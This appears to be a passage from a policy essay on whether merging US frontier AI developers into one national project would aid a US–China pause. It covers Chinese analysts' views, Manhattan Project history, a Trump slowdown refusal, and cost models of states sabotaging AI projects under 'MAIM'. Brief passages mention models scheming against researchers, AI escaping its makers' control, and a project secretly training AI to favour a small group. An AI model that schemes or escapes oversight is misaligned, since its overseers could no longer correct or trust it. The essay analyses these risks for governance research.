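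Little public evidence shows how Chinese leaders took the recommendation, but American critics responded quickly. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called an AGI race a "suicide race" (*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, 2024). Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission had only "threadbare evidence" for its case. The pseudonymous writer Gwern warned in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that Americans who race to avoid losing might create the race they fear.

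Signaling a race would be a serious mistake if China isn't yet racing, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't appear determined to race to superintelligence. Werbach (*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, 2025) likewise found that AGI was less central for leading Chinese developers and that China treated AI mainly as a means to other ends. Xi Jinping has urged the country to take the lead in AI, but the Trump administration subtitled its AI plan "Winning the Race". The difference is one of degree, since China's developers are still trying hard to catch up, but it suggests that an American merger could make China's effort considerably more intense.

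Chinese analysts had more to say about the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The mission aims to combine federal scientific data, the national laboratories' supercomputers and automated experiments, and to work with technology companies on problems such as nuclear fusion, new materials and semiconductors. The US government called it the largest consolidation of federal scientific resources since the Apollo programme and compared it to the Manhattan Project.

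Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Li Yan directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank. Li thought the order was clearly aimed at China even though it named no country, but saw the Manhattan label as little more than a way to rally political support. The atomic bomb came from concentrating wartime resources on a specific engineering problem, whereas AI advances through constant changes to data, algorithms and computing. Li expected the competition to be long and doubted that any central platform could control such a decentralised process.

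This is mildly encouraging for premise 3, because a well-placed Chinese analyst judged the programme by what it would do rather than by its alarming label. But a real merger would weaken some of Li's reasons for doubting the programme. Li pointed to the difficulty of getting government agencies, universities and technology giants to share their data and intellectual property, and a merger would be meant to overcome that difficulty. The Genesis Mission also left the frontier developers separate. Li was publishing in English, so the article may differ from the advice Chinese officials receive in private.

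Lu Chuanying of Tongji University took the Genesis Mission more seriously in Tsinghua University's *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States* (2026), a collection in Chinese. Lu places it in a systematic American push towards AGI that goes back to 2016. In this account, the United States concentrates its resources on breakthroughs in frontier models and relies on a few large companies to make them, while China spreads AI through its economy and does not name AGI as a goal in its strategy documents. Someone who already sees American policy this way would probably see a merger as part of the same push, and would need strong evidence to believe that its purpose was to stop that push.

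Qi Haotian of Peking University, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, argues that the contest over military AI is not a true security dilemma, because both countries are dissatisfied with the status quo and hope that technology will change it in their favour. If the same is true of frontier AI, some of each side's suspicion is correct, and better communication won't remove it. More hopefully, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that produced the collection, reports that Chinese and American experts in unofficial talks often have the same fears about where AI is heading.

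None of these writers speaks for the Chinese leadership, and none was responding to a merger of frontier developers. Their articles suggest that Chinese readers would start by assuming an American merger was at least partly about China, and would judge it by what it did.

### Secrecy can give a project away

The Manhattan Project shows how a rival might react to an unannounced project. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. Early in 1942 he looked through foreign physics journals for responses to this work. He found none, and noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. He inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Moscow restarted its uranium research that autumn.

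Soviet spies had reported on British bomb research in 1941, so Flyorov's letter may have strengthened a suspicion Moscow already had. But his inference was right, and he made it without access to any secrets. The American physicists had kept quiet to avoid helping an enemy, but in doing so they gave evidence of their work to the Soviet Union, an ally that would soon become a rival.

A merged AI project would probably leave a similar gap. If hundreds of well-known researchers changed employer within a few weeks and then stopped publishing, Chinese analysts would hardly need spies to notice. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI breakthroughs to remain fairly visible because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to announce them. A merger could remove both conditions. Secrecy would also hide any evidence that the project was working on safety, so China would know the project existed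 without seeing the best reason not to fear it.

### The cost of sending a different signal

The easiest remedy would be a change in rhetoric. An administration could avoid comparisons with the Manhattan Project and stop talking about winning. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. But he also warns that reputations change slowly, that foreign audiences notice whatever confirms their suspicions, and that they believe actions over words when the two conflict. A new slogan would also have to compete with statements like Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

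The two governments could instead announce their mergers together, as the first step towards a hold. A government seeking dominance would have less reason to do this, because it would be warning its rival and committing itself to talks. It might still agree if it expected its rival to merge developers anyway, or if it wanted political cover for its own project. A joint announcement would therefore be stronger evidence than a speech that a government was not seeking dominance, but weaker evidence than inspections.

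The main drawback of a joint announcement is that Washington and Beijing would have to reach an agreement before they merged anything. Merging is supposed to make bargaining easier, so they would need some of that cooperation before merging could produce it. Either government could also hold up the other's merger. China would give up the safety of having many developers, and the United States would be encouraging its main rival to concentrate its chips and researchers. If the talks then failed, each country would face a stronger opponent, and the one that expected to lose might consider sabotage.

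Merging in stages would reduce the risk that a rival sees the merger as the start of a race. Jervis notes that parties find it easier to trust each other when they break one large transaction into a series of small ones, because each can check that the other has kept its word before going further. Each country might move a tenth of its frontier compute into its national project at a time, and wait for the other to do the same before moving more. This would take longer, and developers still outside the projects could keep racing in the meantime.

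The governments at least have a channel for discussing such a plan. The two presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin government talks on AI, according to the Tsinghua collection. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a podcast recorded before Xi's planned visit to Washington on 24 September, also discussed the prospect of bilateral AI talks.

Openness about research would be harder to fake. A project that kept publishing its safety work and let its researchers speak at conferences would avoid the silence that Flyorov noticed. But publishing safety research alone might not convince China, because a country that was racing could do the same while keeping its most powerful methods secret. Publishing those methods would be much stronger evidence, but the United States could lose most of its lead, and developers in third countries would find it easier to reach the agreed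 limit. Those who want a national project mainly for security, such as Harris and Harris, would no longer get most of what they wanted from it.

Mueller also points out that transparency may calm a rival but help it attack. Katzke and Futerman describe the same conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets, which political scientists consider a major reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the chips that train frontier AI away from those that serve the military, so that inspectors at one site would learn little about the other. This would require building and guarding separate facilities, and the armed forces could not borrow the project's chips when they needed them.

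The United States could also share control of the project with its allies. Mueller suggests that even a group of countries that excluded China might reassure Beijing if the allies seemed able to restrain Washington. The United States would have to give those allies a real veto, because a country that intended to race could easily accept partners that had no power to stop it.

The United States would give up very little by confirming where its data centres are and how much power they use, but China would learn little that it hadn't already seen from satellites. To change China's mind about what the sites are for, Washington would have to let China check what the chips are doing, perhaps before China had agreed to stop anything itself.

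## Whether a national project makes its own country less willing to stop

Letting Chinese inspectors into an American project would achieve little if the American government then refused to stop. Premise 4 is that merging a country's AI developers into one project does not make that country less willing to stop. In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slowdown, and the president, who would control a national project, turned them down. This is evidence against the premise for the United States.

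Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* is still the most careful analysis of the premise. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published the research note in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. It lists ways a merger could make a pause easier or harder, and readers added several more in the online comments.

### What merging could do to the American lead

Davidson and Hadshar begin with the size of the lead. A country that is far ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety without losing first place, so a larger lead should weaken the pressure to race. Merging would put American compute behind one project, which should speed it up. The United States might therefore go faster now so that it can go more slowly later, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

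Several things could cancel the gain. China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it more efficiently. A single project would probably have more bureaucracy, and it might innovate less because fewer teams would be trying different ideas. One reader thought a merger would slow progress massively, as they believed had happened in nuclear fusion once most of the money went to a single reactor design. Other readers disputed this history, saying fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics.

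Davidson and Hadshar accepted that they had treated a slow American project only as a threat to the US lead, though someone worried about safety might welcome it. A slow project delays dangerous AI as long as the United States stays ahead, but it also lets China get closer.

Theft matters too, because a lead helps little if China can copy the leader's model. Davidson and Hadshar think a single project would be more secure, but that China would try harder to steal from it. A reader objected that a thief would have three chances with three companies. If the thief had a 50% chance of stealing from a single project and a 33% chance of stealing from each of three companies, the chance of stealing from at least one company would be 70%. One of the two authors replied that the government could probably secure between two and five projects to a high standard.

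### Six extra months

An example shows how these effects combine. Suppose the United States would reach the agreed level of capability in 18 months and China in 24, a six-month American lead. Pooling compute brings the American date forward by six months. China then speeds up enough to remove none, half or all of that gain. The last two columns of the table show how long an American pause would last if the president is willing to use half or only a quarter of the lead for safety.

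| Case | US arrives (month) | China arrives (month) | Lead (months) | Pause using half the lead | Pause using a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies stay separate | 18 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Merger, China doesn't respond | 12 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Merger, China removes half the gain | 12 | 21 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Merger, China removes all of it | 12 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

If the president's willingness to pause stays the same, merging lengthens the pause or leaves it unchanged. But if the president would have used half the lead for a pause before the merger and will use only a quarter after it, because the government has promised the public a victory over China, the pause will last at least about six weeks and at most three months. The separate companies would have had three months anyway. If bureaucracy also delays the project by three months, the three leads after a merger shrink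 to nine, six and three months.

Merging also has a drawback that can't be seen from the size of the lead. Without an agreement, an American pause has to end by the time China reaches the agreed level, and merging never delays that date. If China doesn't respond, the United States has six fewer months before it reaches that level and six more afterwards, which is a good exchange if AI systems at that level can do much of the safety research. If China responds fully, the United States still loses the earlier months but gains none afterwards, because China also reaches the level six months sooner.

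None of these pauses is likely to be long enough. Even a pause that used the full 12-month lead would be much shorter than the few years that Kokotajlo hopes would be enough for AI researchers. A longer pause requires China's agreement. The lead could still give the two governments time to negotiate that agreement, and it would give the United States more time to discover a secret Chinese project before it caught up.

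Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the overall effect of merging on the US–China race is unclear, but their best guess is that the race would probably intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal American models. They might be wrong if China lacked the chips to respond or the American merger went surprisingly well.

### When leaders treat a lead as something to protect

The hopeful part of this reasoning assumes that leaders treat a lead as time they can spend. Davidson and Hadshar say in a footnote that this is more likely to hold if the winner takes everything, the governments are fully rational, and they judge the size of the lead correctly.

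In September 2026 President Trump treated the American lead over China as a reason not to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown, Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails but also worried about losing the country's lead.

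Two weeks later, after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also rejected cooperation with China, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In the terms of the example, he seemed willing to give up almost none of the lead, and doubling the lead doesn't help if a president won't give up any of it.

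Trump's position may be less rigid than it sounds. The two governments had just agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump also announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large technology companies on AI concerns, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A different president might see the lead differently. Neither leader seemed interested in a slowdown, according to Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), so the reluctance is not only American.

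The companies' request may also have been partly self-interested, as Trump's allies said. A coordinated slowdown would protect whichever companies were ahead, and asking for one is much easier than carrying it out. But merging the companies in the autumn of 2026 would still have moved the decision from people who said they wanted to slow down to someone who said he didn't.

### Who promoted the race in Washington

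If the companies want a slowdown, they face an American fear of losing to China that many of them helped to spread. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that fear back to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

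Companies cited competition with China to argue for whatever they needed at the time. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The data company Scale AI and the defence contractor Palantir used the Chinese threat to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large contracts. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with a warning that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. In its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including when it argued for looser copyright rules.

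Legislators from both parties took up the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development with American values, and that several senators then repeated the link. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both saying at a May 2025 hearing that America should beat China.

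This evidence shows that many companies gained from the story, but not that they invented the rivalry or didn't believe in it. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported two of the research organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's policy on China. The industry was also divided over exports. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology everywhere.

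An executive order planned for May 2026 shows how the argument affects a particular decision. The order would have set up government testing of advanced models, but Trump called it off hours before the signing ceremony. He didn't want to get in the way of the American lead, according to Binkley and O'Brien's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to cancel it, and that OpenAI had supported it. Musk and Meta denied influencing the decision, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026).

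China may have been only the public reason for Trump's decision. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Much of his own movement favours regulating AI (Fortune, *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, 2026), so the decision wasn't an obvious way to please voters. Twelve days later he signed the order that set up voluntary testing.

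Merging would change who lobbies. Companies that had joined a national project would no longer need to fight regulation of their own products, and an important source of the story that the US is racing China might disappear. But the project would need enormous sums from Congress, perhaps every year. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Officials seeking money for the project would know this too. A president who later wanted to pause would have to explain to Congress why the country should do so after paying so much to get ahead.

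A merger is more likely to make the United States less willing to stop under an undecided president, because a large project backed by a public promise could commit the country to continuing before the time came to stop. Supporters of a merger could reply that American politics is already so full of talk about winning that a merger would hardly make it worse, and that may be right under the present administration.

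### The Manhattan Project after the German bomb

The Manhattan Project continued after its first justification was gone. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and many scientists later joined the project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to having one, but the project continued, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

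Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, asked to go home when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's director, remarking at a dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally and was losing thousands of soldiers a day. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany had no bomb program.

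Rotblat gave several reasons why others stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, which they wanted to settle before debating its use. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide.

Secrecy also kept Rotblat's example from spreading, because his colleagues had little chance to learn that he had concluded the work no longer had a purpose. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file of accusations that he was a spy. Rotblat showed that the accusations were false, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official reason for his departure was that he was worried about his wife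 in Poland.

An AI project might gather momentum in the same ways. Its researchers would be eager to see the next result, and its rules would stop anyone who resigned from explaining why. Its original justification would also be more likely to last, because China would still be a rival after a merger, whereas Germany was about to be defeated. Gwern argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders should have asked what they would do with a nuclear monopoly before the Soviet Union ended it, and that people who want to beat China to AGI have no good answer to the equivalent question. A government could prepare an answer by writing a stopping point into the law that creates its project, though a later Congress could remove it.

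The comparison has limits. The United States was still at war with Japan, so its leaders had a new reason to continue that most Americans would have accepted. No other country was offering to stop in return, as China would under a hold. Scientists also didn't expect the bomb to escape its makers' control, and the fear that AI will do so might persuade more researchers to resign than Rotblat's reasons persuaded physicists. Rotblat was also writing about 40 years later. Since no private company was building a bomb, the case can't show whether companies would have stopped sooner.

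Governments do sometimes stop their own projects. Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, although this was easier because the country had nuclear weapons. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would find it much harder to stop developing it.

### Why a government might find it easier to stop

A state project could still have advantages over a company in a pause. A company that stops training loses customers to its rivals and has to answer to its shareholders, whereas a publicly funded project has no products to launch. This advantage depends on how the project is designed. Harris and Harris's project, for example, would still have private investors, who might object to a long pause.

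Stopping one project also means persuading fewer people, as a reader pointed out to Davidson and Hadshar, who agreed. The same reader added that a government closely supervising several companies might be able to stop them all just as easily. Another reader suggested that if researchers in a single project saw early signs that a model was scheming against them, they could investigate before going further. A company would have to worry about competitors who hadn't seen the signs or had chosen to ignore them.

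Officials who worked with the AI every day might take its dangers more seriously. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank executives to an urgent meeting about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to Binkley and O'Brien, such worries led to the push for government testing. Some officials did respond to the danger, but the president overruled them. The same abilities can also make officials more eager to continue, because a model that can break into banks can also be used against an enemy's networks.

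Ending the rivalry between American companies is probably the clearest gain, but it also removes a reason for them to examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible. In the comments, Davidson argued that strong experimental proof of scheming would change the behaviour of every developer and regulator, and that the world would be less likely to get it if only one of the top five laboratories survived. A government is more likely to stop if it has such proof, but a single project might not look for it or might keep it secret.

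Davidson was responding to a reader who had compared building advanced AI to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic, so that more projects mean more draws. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building an AI that causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. Davidson replied that one good project might save the others by finding an alignment method they could copy. He granted that the urn comparison could become the more accurate one once AI was far beyond human ability, which is when a hold would matter most.

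### The price of having only one project

Even if a national project found it easier to stop, Davidson and Hadshar would still lean against merging, because one project would have far more power than any single company has now. It would have no American competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. The rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, since nobody would be competing to sell it. The project would also work more closely with the president, who could give it much more attention than several companies would get.

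All this would make a coup easier. The people in charge could keep the best AI for themselves, or secretly train it to favour a small group, and few outsiders could tell. The government could require the project to share its models and submit to oversight, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that the project would obey such rules once it was powerful enough to ignore them. A hold could prolong the danger, because one small group would control the country's most capable AI for as long as the safety research took.

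In the comments, Davidson suggested limiting the project to safety tests and the first and most expensive stage of training, while more than five private companies adapt and sell the models. This would leave only one organisation to stop, and it would have less influence over the economy and politics. He thought more work was needed to show that anyone could hold the project to those limits.

How much the risk of a coup should count depends on how large the other dangers are. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than the estimates of many people who work on the problem. Someone who put it at 50% might accept much more concentration of power for a better chance of a pause. In a later comment, apparently by Davidson, the writer had become more worried about racing. The writer still thought two projects were probably better than one,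 but also thought two were probably better than six.

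## Whether a national project invites sabotage or attack

A national project powerful enough to worry Americans might worry the Chinese government even more, and Beijing could try to damage it before the two countries reached a deal. Premise 5 is that merging does not provoke preventive action, meaning sabotage or attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The premise probably holds for open war, because both countries have nuclear weapons. It looks much weaker for covert sabotage, because the attacker loses little by trying it. A serious race would probably bring sabotage even if the companies stayed separate, but merging them could give the attacker more to gain.

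### Promises that a stronger state could break

War is destructive, so two governments should usually prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could win by fighting. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight before that happens. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war in this way even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

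A simplified condition shows when a rival should act. Suppose China has a share *p* of the two countries' combined power today, and would have a smaller share *q* if an American superintelligence project succeeded. Left alone, the project succeeds with probability π. Preventive action stops an otherwise successful project with probability *s*, and costs China *c*, in the same units as its share of power. If China waits, it can expect a share of

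*p* − π(*p* − *q*)

and if it acts, it can expect

*p* − (1 − *s*)π(*p* − *q*) − *c*.

Acting is therefore better when

*s* × π × (*p* − *q*) > *c*.

As an invented example, suppose *p* is 0.45, *q* is 0.05, π is 0.9 and *s* is 0.5. China can then expect a share of 0.09 if it waits and 0.27 if it acts, before subtracting its losses from acting. The gain of 0.18 is too small to justify a war in which it would lose 0.30, but more than enough to justify sabotage in which it would lose 0.02. The same condition would apply to an American government watching a Chinese project.

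The United States would have good reason to offer China a share of power in return for leaving the project alone. If it promised China 30% of the power after the project succeeded, waiting would have an expected value of about 0.32 for China, more than sabotage would, and the project would avoid damage. But an American government that held 95% of the power could break the promise, and China could do little about it.

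Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, looked for ways to make such a promise believable and found it hard when a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks heavy today, such as a damaged reputation or the loss of a large sum of money, might matter little to a country that had a vastly larger economy and no longer needed partners. American intentions could also change, since new leaders may take over and power may change the people who hold it.

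Real governments would be less certain, which makes reassurance easier. Chinese leaders might doubt that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States is close to it, or that Washington would use it to threaten China's survival. If they thought a successful project had only a 50% chance of taking away their share of power, the gain from acting would fall from 0.18 to 0.09. This would still justify sabotage that lost China 0.02, but it would rule out many of the more serious attacks. A promise also needs to last only until the time when China expects to catch up.

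### Why sabotage needs so little chance of success

With the same figures, a war in which the attacker loses 0.30 is worthwhile only if it has at least an 83% chance of stopping the project. Sabotage in which the attacker loses 0.02 is worthwhile even with a 6% chance. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that defences deter an attacker only if it would lose a lot by attacking, and with some attacks on AI it would lose very little. China could go after chip factories, power lines, the models or the people who work on them. If a defender protected most of these, China could still attack the weakest one.

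Threats of retaliation deter large attacks better than small ones. To cripple the American AI industry with missiles, China would have to do a great deal of visible damage and risk a military response. If a training run were corrupted or a substation caught fire, the United States might not know who was responsible, and few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over a software fault.

Fearon himself doubts that the stakes are as high as a fall from 0.45 to 0.05 suggests. In the same collection, he argues that AI is unlikely to let one country disarm another that has nuclear weapons. For a first strike to succeed, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, with thousands of steps that nobody could test in advance. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs across the border instead. North Korea has about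 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons still make it very dangerous to invade. If he is right, China could fall far behind in AI and remain secure against conquest.

Fearon's argument greatly weakens the case for war, but not for sabotage. If nuclear weapons kept China's share at 0.35 after an American success, the gain from acting would fall to 0.045. That is far below the cost of any war, but more than twice the assumed cost of sabotage. Mueller adds that leaders act on their beliefs about a technology, which may be wrong. A Chinese leader who wrongly expected to lose the country's nuclear deterrent would have the same motive to act as one who was right.

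*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, and its later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examine which conditions would push states towards attack. The later version puts the probability of war low in absolute terms, and finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If so, a successful American project might be more likely to lead to an American attack than a Chinese one, because Washington could be tempted to strike Chinese data centres before China caught up. Beijing would have to consider this while the American project was still being built.

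Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless, especially if its leaders still regarded superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

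China might have a reason to leave an American project alone. Mueller suggests that its leaders may be content to follow quickly, letting the Americans make the expensive discoveries and then using them better. Sabotage would then destroy research that China hoped to copy, so spying would make more sense. This strategy depends on China being able to stay close behind. It would look much less safe if the American project were about to automate its own research, or if a merger improved security enough to keep spies out.

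### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the United States and China may soon deter each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, rather than retaliate afterward as in nuclear deterrence.

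A state could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want both sides to understand this order of escalation, so that a government has a chance to back down at each step. They also propose building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They say they do not advocate attacks and are describing incentives that states already have.

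The theory leads them to oppose an American Manhattan Project for AGI. A vast, well-guarded complex would be easy to see, its purpose would be obvious, and it would be hard to protect. They think the project's supporters wrongly assume that China would accept lasting American dominance, or the risk that an American AI might escape control, without trying to stop the project.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* reaches a similar conclusion from the beliefs that motivate a race. People who want the United States to build superintelligence first often assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states will do what they must to survive. If both assumptions are true, Chinese leaders have a very strong reason to attack before the United States finishes. If superintelligence would not bring such an advantage, there is much less need to race for it. This trap applies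 especially to a merger that a president has justified as the way to win, because telling Congress that the project is decisive would also give Chinese leaders a reason to sabotage it.

The trap applies less fully to supporters of a capability hold. They can believe that superintelligence would be decisive and still want a national project, because their aim is for both countries to stop before building it. They would still have to convince China of that aim before any deal existed.

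### Doubts about detection, red lines and escalation

MAIM requires each government to know when the other has gone too far. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing programme, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence and sabotage it needlessly, or they might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Either government might also attack early for fear that the other was about to.

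AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites, and describes this as a serious problem for anyone trying to follow their progress. A merger would give Chinese intelligence one organisation to watch. This might make a mistaken attack less likely if inspectors could see inside, but more likely if the project were secret and analysts had to guess what was happening in a single enormous building.

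*Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that MAIM has no workable red line. Hendrycks has proposed one at the point where thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI thinks this is much too late, because the remaining steps could be very quick. A developer could also approach the line gradually, giving its AI a little more of the research each month without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. MIRI suggests an earlier red line that outsiders could monitor more easily, such as making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in data centres to train frontier AI.

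A red line on gathering chips would be awkward for supporters of merging, because moving a country's frontier compute into one national project is roughly what it would forbid. A government that merged its developers to prepare for a hold could cross the line before negotiations began.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has wanted to test the threshold. The paper also says that most projections give automated research months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Both replies have some force. But any victim would notice such a cyberattack, while a secret change in how a laboratory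 does its research might leave no outward sign.

Sabotage also might not work. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a team that discovered tampering could resume from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games that MIRI's writer had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also doubts that anyone could credibly threaten to destroy hundreds of separate targets.

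A delay may be worth more than these critics allow, though. If China is only four to eight months behind, sabotage that delayed the American project by a year could put China in front. A government that wanted to win would find this attractive even if the damage was temporary.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if better protection made projects highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missiles. It argues that this would be dangerously unstable, because a frightened government would have no option between a protest and an act of war.

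### What changes when there is only one target

Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that would accompany any race to superintelligence. The same complaint is partly fair against opponents of merging who blame a national project for the risk of sabotage. China would also fear a successful American company, and it may not see much difference between the company and the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. These writers treated the private company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

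Comparing three American companies with one project, while keeping everything else the same, shows what merging adds. Each company could reach superintelligence alone, so China would have to stop all three. If each attempt at sabotage has an independent 50% chance of working, and each missile attack a 90% chance, the earlier values of π, *p* and *q* give the largest loss that China would accept.

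| American target | Chance that sabotage stops everything | Highest cost China would accept | Chance that missiles stop everything | Highest cost China would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate companies | 12.5% | 0.045 | 73% | 0.26 |
| One project at one site | 50% | 0.18 | 90% | 0.32 |
| One site, well protected against sabotage | 5% | 0.018 | 90% | 0.32 |

China would sabotage the separate companies too if doing so meant a loss of 0.02, so the merger doesn't create the motive. But the merger quadruples the largest loss China would accept to carry out sabotage, from 0.045 to 0.18. A cyberattack that meant a loss of 0.10, because it carried a serious risk of retaliation, would make sense against the merged project but not against the companies.

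A saboteur would have to hit every company to destroy a country's whole AI programme, but a thief needs to get into only one to steal its secrets. Merging the companies can therefore protect the country's secrets while making its whole programme easier to destroy.

The bottom row of the table shows the problem Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. Excellent security makes low-effort sabotage pointless but doesn't stop missiles, and with China's assumed loss from war at 0.30, attacking a single site is just worthwhile. If that loss were more than 0.36, no attack would be worthwhile, even one certain to work, and a war between two nuclear powers could easily be that damaging.

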